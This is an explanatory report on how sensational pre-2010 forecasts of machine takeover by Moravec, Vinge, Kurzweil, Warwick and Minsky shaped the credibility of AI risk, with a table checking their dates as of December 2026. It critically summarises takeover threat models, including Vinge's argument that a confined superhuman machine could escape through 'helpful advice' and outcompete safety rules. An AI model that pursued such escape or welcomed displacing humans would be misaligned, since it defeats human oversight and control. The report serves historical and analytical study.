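# Sensational academic warnings about AI before 2010 and their effect on the topic's credibility

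## Why computer scientists distrusted grand claims about AI

Before 2010, a handful of academics and futurists told the public that machines would overtake humanity and might rule or destroy it. They included Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer; Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading; and Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains. Academics who later warned of the same danger more cautiously found many computer scientists unwilling to take the subject seriously. One explanation is that the earlier forecasts had damaged its credibility. But computer scientists also had an older reason for distrust, because leading figures in artificial intelligence (AI) had been making ambitious public promises and failing to keep them since the field's early years.

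In this report, superintelligence means a machine much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability as machines design better machines. It underlies many accounts of the singularity, a predicted point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable or radically different. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A prediction of machine takeover or catastrophe is sensational when its author states it with more drama or confidence than the argument supports. An alarming conclusion alone does not make it sensational. Stigma is the professional harm that comes from being seen to take a subject seriously, whatever the merits of the arguments. A researcher may lose grants, jobs or the respect of colleagues.

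### Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea that machines might take control is older than the electronic computer. The novelist Samuel Butler put it forward in his 1872 satire *Erewhon*. The academics who took it up in the early years of computing hedged it heavily. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, raised it on two separate occasions in 1951, in a talk on BBC radio and in a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". In the lecture he supposed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He therefore thought it probable that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and that people should expect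 them to take control at some stage.

In a radio broadcast, Turing called the prospect of machines taking control "remote" but not "astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, combines this broadcast with a lecture Turing gave, so that the takeover directly follows an estimate of timing, although the lecture gave no date for a takeover and the broadcast allowed up to a thousand years.

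Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but could not foresee the strategy it would produce.

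Wiener argued that a machine's speed could make it dangerous, because people might eventually be able to understand any machine but still do so too late to matter. Being able to switch it off would not solve this, because someone must also know when to do it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. Wiener also warned about giving machines the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine that had learned to fight from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire.

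None of this depends on a machine more intelligent than a person. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. He wrote dramatically that machines came closer to dominance as they grew more capable, but he was careful about dates. He reported that friends who worked on chess programs expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, and declined to make his own prediction because he was not a chess expert.

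I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime code-breaking, made the argument that later writers relied on most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. According to Muehlhauser, Good had described this process in 1959, before his 1965 paper made it famous. The definition implies that the machine could design a better successor, but an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink with each generation, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

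Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations can easily leave out this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* stops just before it, as does the version that Gizmodo printed, which ends there with an ellipsis. In other respects, though, Good was the least guarded of the three. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he wrote that human survival depended on building it early, which makes his paper at least as much a recommendation as a warning.

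### What the field promised

Researchers inside the new discipline were more confident. AI took its name and its first research programme from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many of those who attended predicted machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, forecast in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. American Heritage (2001), in a retrospective on the field, cites both this forecast and a 1967 prediction by Marvin Minsky of MIT that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By 1982 Minsky was calling the problem one of the hardest science had ever taken on.

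Simon's unconditional forecast named an outcome and a deadline, and by 1985 it had clearly failed. It was also a promise rather than a warning, which affects what its failure can prove. A missed deadline is good evidence against confident deadlines. The absence of an ultraintelligent machine at the end of the twentieth century also counts against Good's estimate that one was "more probable than not". Neither failure bears on Wiener's claim that a fast machine with the wrong purpose is hard to stop, but people who had watched the deadlines pass may not have distinguished between these claims.

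Popular writing made it harder for readers who knew the subject only from magazines to tell engineering arguments from fairy tales. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, told the readers of Fortune that the computer had made an ancient fear real and immediate in a way no earlier invention had, and he listed Frankenstein's monster, the sorcerer's apprentice and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Wiener had also used the sorcerer's apprentice, but to illustrate a point about feedback.

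### Shakey in Life magazine

The most notorious case came in 1970 and concerned Shakey, a wheeled robot that Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and their colleagues had built at the Stanford Research Institute in California. An operator typed in an instruction, and Shakey navigated a room of large objects using a video camera, a range-finder and a radio link to a mainframe computer. The robot became modestly famous, with profiles in the New York Times, National Geographic and Life, according to the Stanford News article *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*.

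The journalist Brad Darrach wrote the profile in Life, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). He described watching the robot receive the order to push a block off a platform, search several rooms for it, fetch a ramp, roll up it and nudge the block over the edge. The subtitle advertised the "fascinating and fearsome reality" of a machine with a mind of its own. The contents page of the issue, dated 20 November, dropped "fascinating" but kept "fearsome" (Life, 1970).

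The robot did perform the feat with the ramp, and *1967*, an illustrated history of the robot, has photographs of the same manoeuvre from October 1969. But Darrach's interpretation of the feat went beyond what it showed. He wrote that he felt gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was thinking what he was thinking. He also claimed that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, it could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, gathering rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. Yet he reported that the robot could handle only about 100 words of written English.

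Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach reported that he checked this with other researchers, and many found the timetable wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply, but he wrote that all of them agreed the machine would come. He also reported Minsky's doubt that limited human minds could control such a machine. Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

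Minsky later disputed the forecast of three to eight years, saying Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach's details call for some caution, since he gave Turing's first name as Ronald. But Minsky had already publicly predicted such a machine "within a generation", so the dispute is mostly about how soon he expected it. If a generation is about 25 years, the forecast printed in Life was at most about a third as long.

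American Heritage dates the remark about pets to 1967 and gives a bleaker version, in which computers within ten years "won't even keep us as pets". The version in Life applies only once computers have gained control. It follows a passage, less widely repeated than the joke, in which Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert argue that someone must solve the problem of control before computers run any system essential to society's survival.

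Darrach also wrote that many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". He attributed this to their being mostly hardware engineers, preoccupied with the mechanical operations of their machines. Computer scientists were therefore already contemptuous of such talk by 1970, decades before Warwick or de Garis became known for it, and their target was one of the most eminent people in AI. The article also combined two separate claims, a short timetable and a loss of human control, so when the predicted machine had not appeared by 1978, readers had an easy excuse to dismiss both.

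### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

AI's first serious institutional setback came in Britain, over unmet promises rather than fears of takeover. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, found that discoveries in AI had nowhere produced the major impact its researchers had promised. A central difficulty was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a table of toy blocks fails in an ordinary room. Lighthill judged industrial automation and computer models of the nervous system more favourably than the general-purpose robots that were meant to connect the two.

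Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built Freddy, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that could assemble model cars and boats from a kit of parts. One of its builders later judged it probably the most advanced hand-eye system of its time. The work stopped in the mid-1970s, in part because of the unfavourable study for the research council, according to Nilsson (2010), who had worked on Shakey. The group suffered for promises that other people had made on behalf of the whole field, even though its own machine worked.

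An AI winter is a period when AI loses funding and standing after its promises have failed. Histories of the field usually count two. The first began in the mid-1970s in the United States and Britain. The second began in the late 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on expert systems, which were programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, and on special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987.

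Researchers anticipated the second AI winter. The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed the idea. Roger Schank, one of the speakers, had lived through the funding shortages of the 1970s and thought that business enthusiasm was out of control. The panel described a chain reaction, modeled on nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, the press would frighten funders, and serious research would end. Since the damage would spread through the field's reputation, a researcher who believed in this mechanism had a practical reason to object when a colleague made extravagant claims to a journalist.

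Outsiders also kept track of AI researchers' predictions. In 1983 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered a plan by Japan's trade ministry and major electronics firms to build intelligent computers within a decade. The reviewer remarked that, by the standards Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had evidently held twenty-five years earlier, not much remained to be done. But if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the reviewer thought the prospects for anything like full success were very dim. On this view, AI researchers had not only missed their dates but also described modest programs in words that properly apply to minds.

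### Avoiding the name

Some researchers responded by changing their vocabulary. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that, at the field's low point, computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. The habit predated the AI winters. In 1967 the trade magazine Electronics reported that Minsky was working on what he liked to call a visually controlled manipulator. He and the few other pioneers generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational associations with science fiction. Overpromising and science fiction could evidently stigmatize AI, including its most ordinary technical work, without anyone having predicted a takeover.

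Sociologists call the wider pattern "boundary-work". Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to draw a social line between it and activities they regard as non-science. He found it likely when scientists want to expand into territory that another profession claims, to keep authority and resources to themselves by labelling rivals within their own ranks "pseudo" or "amateur", or to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for unwelcome consequences. He added that scientists no doubt use the same style to mark off disciplines and specialties within science.

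Gieryn's account explains why a field under financial pressure would want to distance itself from members who made grand predictions. It does not imply that the field was wrong or insincere in doing so, and Gieryn explicitly declined to accuse his scientists of bad faith. After Simon's deadline had passed and AI had gone through two winters, a computer scientist could reject a forecast of robot rule on the evidence and protect the next grant application at the same time, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

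One of Gieryn's cases was phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept its champion, George Combe, out of science by arguing that only specialists could judge scientific claims. That argument was little use against Moravec or Warwick, who were specialists with university posts in robotics and cybernetics.

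## The singularity forecasts of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Moravec was an established robotics researcher who had spent most of the 1970s working on a robot that could cross a room and had helped to found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon in 1980. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and won awards for his science fiction. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor and writer who held no academic post. All three expected machines to overtake human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, mainly because computing kept getting cheaper. Simon had given only a deadline, but these three published their calculations, or at least the trend they relied on, so readers can check their reasoning as well as their dates.

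### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, which gives:

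1,000,000 regions × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If brain tissue computes as much as the same volume of retina, the whole brain performs the equivalent of about 100 trillion instructions a second. In 1999 Moravec repeated the calculation by weight in the *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots". The retina's image-processing tissue weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. That gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded to 100 trillion.

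He then plotted the price of computing since 1900. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. If the trend continued, home computers would perform 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

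The weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the rest of the brain, which Moravec himself called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The result also depends on whether one scales by number of neurons or by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the mid-1980s he had scaled by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the answer rose tenfold. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 1 trillion.

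Moravec's estimate amounts to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He was estimating the computing power needed by a very efficient program that reproduces what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Such programs existed for simple vision but not for most of what a brain does.

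Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 trillion instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If Moravec's brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as reasonable, so the match gives the estimate little support.

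Even large errors in the estimate, however, change the date little. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the date by just over three years and a thousandfold error by ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of comparison in a 1998 academic paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He allowed for the possibility that a computer must simulate every neuron, which he put at 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He estimated that supercomputers would still reach that speed by 2015 or 2024, depending on how quickly hardware improved.

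### From hardware to intelligence

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and Moravec expected one because, over thirty years of robot vision, each ability had appeared once researchers had machines fast enough for it. At 1 million instructions a second, a computer could follow a white line. At 10 million it could track complicated grey patches, which was enough for a cruise missile, and at 100 million it could follow a road.

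Moravec also used this to explain why AI had missed its early deadlines. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions a second, because researchers had taken the gains in the form of cheaper machines for more people. In his view, the field was attempting human thought with less computing power than an insect has. His adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, a shortage he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

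Moravec's vision data went up to only about 10 billion instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain, so he had to assume that the pattern held from there up to the full estimate. According to Kurzweil, supercomputers had already reached Moravec's threshold of 100 trillion calculations a second by 2005, yet none of them was intelligent. Moravec could reply that nobody had given those machines to AI researchers. But he would then be conceding that somebody must still find the right programs, and no one can predict from a graph of computer prices when that will happen.

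Moravec had changed his own dates several times. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from later in the decade, proposed a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Around 1978 he changed his estimate to about twenty years, using a supercomputer. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer of sufficient power by 2020 or 2030. Nobody funded the crash programme that the earliest dates assumed, so their failure is weaker evidence against his method than Simon's missed deadline is against Simon's. Moravec later called his 1970s assumptions overoptimistic.

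### A takeover to look forward to

Moravec forecast that robots would displace people separately from the calculation, most vividly in an interview with Charles Platt for the October 1995 issue of Wired. Platt's article, *Superhumanism*, reported his forecast that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Companies would run without human staff, and taxes on them would support everyone from birth. Then some company would go out of business and leave its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would compete, evolve and eventually want the Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

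Moravec welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humanity. He said that they would be humanity's children and that their succession would be no more an extinction than any new generation is. He expected them to recreate human civilisation in simulation out of interest in their own origins. He rated his projection at least 50 percent probable. When Platt asked whether robot companies might cheat on their taxes, Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable and said that writing the laws to control such machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Somebody worried about losing control of AI could have built a research programme on that remark, but Moravec went back to describing how pleasant the outcome would be.

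The forecast is sensational by this report's definition, even though Moravec was cheerful about it. A rough estimate of the brain's computing power might support a date for fast hardware, but it gives no reason to expect a painless conquest from the asteroid belt, let alone to put even odds on one. The critics Platt quoted reacted chiefly to the prospect Moravec was celebrating. Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired professor of computer science at MIT, called Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a long essay for The New York Review of Books. In the remarks Platt reported, neither man disputed the timetable.

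### Vinge's window

Vinge was much less comfortable with the prospect. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, opened with the forecast that technology would provide the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that, shortly after, "the human era will be ended."

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that has it. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend, so his predicted date does not independently support Moravec's.

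Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described once machines more intelligent than people were driving progress. But he thought Good had not pursued the disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining such machines or building rules into them. Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally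 lead to freedom. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. He thought legal bans would fail too, because they would only ensure that somebody else built the machines first.

Vinge's argument that a confined machine could use its advice to get free is serious, but it depends on an unstated condition, that the machine's masters act on the advice. If they ignored everything it produced, it would stay locked up, though they would have had little reason to build it. His argument about competition assumes that rivals are close behind and that governments cannot agree on and enforce a ban. He stated this as a certainty and did not examine it.

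Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and he thought there might be worse ones, such as humanlike minds serving as specialised components of larger ones. He also described a version with immortality and a golden age. He had hoped that strengthening human intelligence with computers would be safer than building a separate machine. By the end he was sure only that this approach deserved consideration, and he noted that it might create a sinister elite. He wrote that he would have preferred to view these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

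Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity never to arrive. The paper therefore contains a possible refutation, a range of dates and the admission that "maybe it won't happen at all", but the opening sentences, the part that a journalist could quote, contain none of these.

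### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil was the most confident about dates. He held that technological progress speeds up at a regular rate, and called this the law of accelerating returns. He began his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it, and insisted that he was serious.

In the questions and answers that accompanied his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the brain at 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected that much computing power to cost about $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, and he expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He predicted that hardware and software together would match human intelligence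 by the end of the 2020s, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in text could not tell it from a human. The singularity would follow in 2045.

A research project on forecasts of AI reconstructed the reasoning behind that last date. According to AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the argument runs as follows:

- All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second. (This is 10^16 for each brain, multiplied by ten billion people.)
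- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10^26, as much as all of humanity.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. Each year's new machines will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

Kurzweil put the singularity at the last stage because he thought the change in the early 2030s would not be profound enough. AI Impacts found no clear reason why machines a billion times stronger than all of humanity would disrupt the world but machines equal to it would not. The dates also require growth from 10^17 to 10^26 between about 2032 and 2045, which means doubling roughly every five months. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil gave for information technology in 2005, the same increase would take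 thirty years and end in the 2060s.

Kurzweil assumed that the growth rate itself grows. If knowledge increases in proportion to existing knowledge, it grows exponentially. If the constant of proportionality also increases exponentially, the result is what *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, calls double exponential growth. A small overestimate of how fast the rate is rising then produces an enormous error in the forecast a few decades out.

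Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He argued that the software would come too, because understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts noted that he never compared this growth with the progress in hardware, so his argument does not show that the two would be ready together.

Kurzweil welcomed the singularity he forecast and expected it to greatly extend lives and end poverty and pollution. He took some dangers seriously, especially engineered viruses, which he considered already an existential threat. He discussed hostile AI only briefly, writing that the only protection against a pathological AI would be a still more intelligent one. When his imaginary questioner objected that this regress never ends, Kurzweil referred the reader to a chapter of his book.

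### Were experts any better at this than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested predictions of this kind as a group. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied risks from advanced AI. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

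Predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A forecast at that distance makes the forecaster's work look relevant and is unlikely to be proved wrong before the forecaster retires. Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts both fall within this range. By Armstrong's midpoint rule, Vinge's window gives 2017, which was 24 years ahead when he wrote, and Kurzweil's 2029 was also 24 years ahead in 2005.

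Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another common suspicion, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death. The researchers were more critical of arguments that infer AI directly from faster computers. They wrote that routine engineering effort is fairly predictable but insight is not, so anyone who extrapolates from hardware has to show that no new insights are needed, which forecasters often failed to do.

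The comparison of experts with non-experts, which was the strongest case against the forecasters, was a mistake. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts traced it to a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for expertise, but it had one for how each person had reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who had profiled Shakey for Life, was among the experts, and Kevin Warwick was among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged their error.

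Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on general-purpose AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The groups were small, but the professions do seem to have differed, and general AI researchers' predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers.

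AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as it explained in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries collected in a biased way. It then added a few missing ones, which left 65 predictions. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for researchers on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a date in public tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

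That difference matters for the subject's reputation, because a newspaper reader in 2005 would have seen the predictions people volunteered, not those given in surveys, and could easily have thought the field more excitable than it was. Elsewhere, AI Impacts judged such predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative. Forecasters who publish a model at least let others examine it. In a later study of famous AI predictions, including Kurzweil's from 1999, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that models generally do better than expert judgment.

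### The dates in December 2026

| Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec: versatile "universal robots" by about 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec: 100 trillion instructions a second in home computers before 2030 | Roughly achieved |
| Moravec: robots at least as good as people at every job by about 2040 | Open |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
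| Kurzweil: 10 quadrillion calculations a second for $1,000 by 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Failed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by the end of the 2020s | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | Open |

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up best. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 56 trillion standard arithmetic operations a second, and several hundred trillion at the lower precision that many AI programs use. These operations are less flexible than the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind, so the comparison is loose, but his forecast, made 27 years earlier, was within a small factor of the actual figure. The card does not give a home computer human-level intelligence, though, and the most capable AI systems run on large numbers of far more expensive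 chips in data centres.

Kurzweil forecast much more computing power, and sooner. The RTX 3080, released in 2020 for $699, performed about 30 trillion operations a second, so on that measure $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he had forecast. The gap is smaller if lower-precision operations are counted, but it remains. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. He expected one to reach 10 quadrillion calculations a second around the end of the 2000s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The German trade magazine Computerwoche listed among his forecasts that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, which no computer can do. His forecast that biotechnology would overcome most major diseases by the end of the 2010s also failed.

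Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which once sounded like the wildest of these claims, has become hard to dismiss. As of December 2026, AI systems often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and chatbots can pass short versions of the Turing test. 80,000 Hours reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within two to five years. It warned that these leaders have products to sell and money to raise, but also ranked them among those who had been most right about recent progress.

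If Kurzweil's date proves correct, his method will deserve only part of the credit. The systems that came close learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, without anyone first reverse-engineering the brain. Moravec foresaw this better. In 1998 he expected learning to replace hand-written programs as computers grew faster, with large machines doing the training and many smaller ones receiving copies of the result. He also ranked theorem-proving and chess as easier for machines than moving about, handling objects and dealing with people. But he expected abstract reasoning to come last, in robots that had already mastered housework, and it came well before they had. Much of the progress came from more computing power, as he had argued against McCarthy, but researchers also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017.

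Vinge's window has four years left. Hardware performance did not level off in the early 2000s, which he had described as a sign of failure. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but chipmakers kept raising total performance by running more processors in parallel. His opening claim, however, did not come true. He predicted in March 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and they did not exist by March 2023.

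Some believers in the old visions still claim more than the technology can do. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with an AI researcher's account of a dinner in Silicon Valley. The host reportedly told guests from the industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction, since people could now upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this in 2026, and no surgeon can transfer a patient's mind to a machine one slice of brain at a time, as Moravec imagined.

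Of the forecasts of human-level AI by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, only Moravec's conditional dates from the 1970s had failed before 2010. Computer scientists who scoffed at Moravec or Kurzweil before then could also cite Simon's failed prediction, the lack of an argument about software, or the strangeness of the conclusions.

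## Kevin Warwick's claim that robots would rule

Warwick argued that humans rule other animals because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans would rule humans. He had conventional credentials. After leaving school at 16 to become an apprentice in telephone exchanges, he took a degree in electrical engineering and a PhD in computer control, and he became professor of cybernetics at Reading in 1988. According to Times Higher Education, he had written more than 300 research papers by 2000.

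Warwick also had practical reasons to seek attention. In the Archives of IT oral history *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), he recalled taking over a department that had about seven academics and too few students, and needed more interesting courses and more research income. Cybernetics suited him because it let him research almost anything with a practical side.

### The argument of *March of the Machines*

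Warwick's book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997 with the subtitle "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World". The next day, Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, gave university readers a short version of the argument:

1. Humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines are becoming more intelligent all the time, and nothing will hold them at the human level. They may never think as people do or be conscious, but they have advantages that people lack, such as spreading one intelligence across a network.
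3. Machines will therefore become far more intelligent than people and take over the dominant position.
4. People will depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

The claim that machines have no biological ceiling is the best supported of these. A skull limits the size of a brain, while engineers can keep adding processors to a computer and computers to a network. This shows that machines could surpass human intelligence, but not that anyone knows how to build such machines or when they will arrive. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's slightly revised edition of the same title, also pointed out that Warwick had compared a machine with a lone brain. In a real conflict, a breakaway group of machines would face human brains working together with all the machines that were still loyal, which Andrew thought made a takeover rather less likely.

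The step from intelligence to dominance is weaker. Andrew noticed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes the argument nearly circular. Under that definition, more intelligent beings dominate, but nobody can know that machines will be more intelligent without already knowing that they will take over. If intelligence is instead something that a test or a game of chess can measure, Warwick needed evidence that it brings power, and his only example was human dominance over other animals.

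Warwick's own article contains a counterexample. He imagined a superhuman born with 1,000 times normal brain power, and thought people could probably sink it in the Thames in concrete boots and sleep soundly afterwards. The superhuman would lose despite its far greater intelligence, because other people would control its circumstances from birth.

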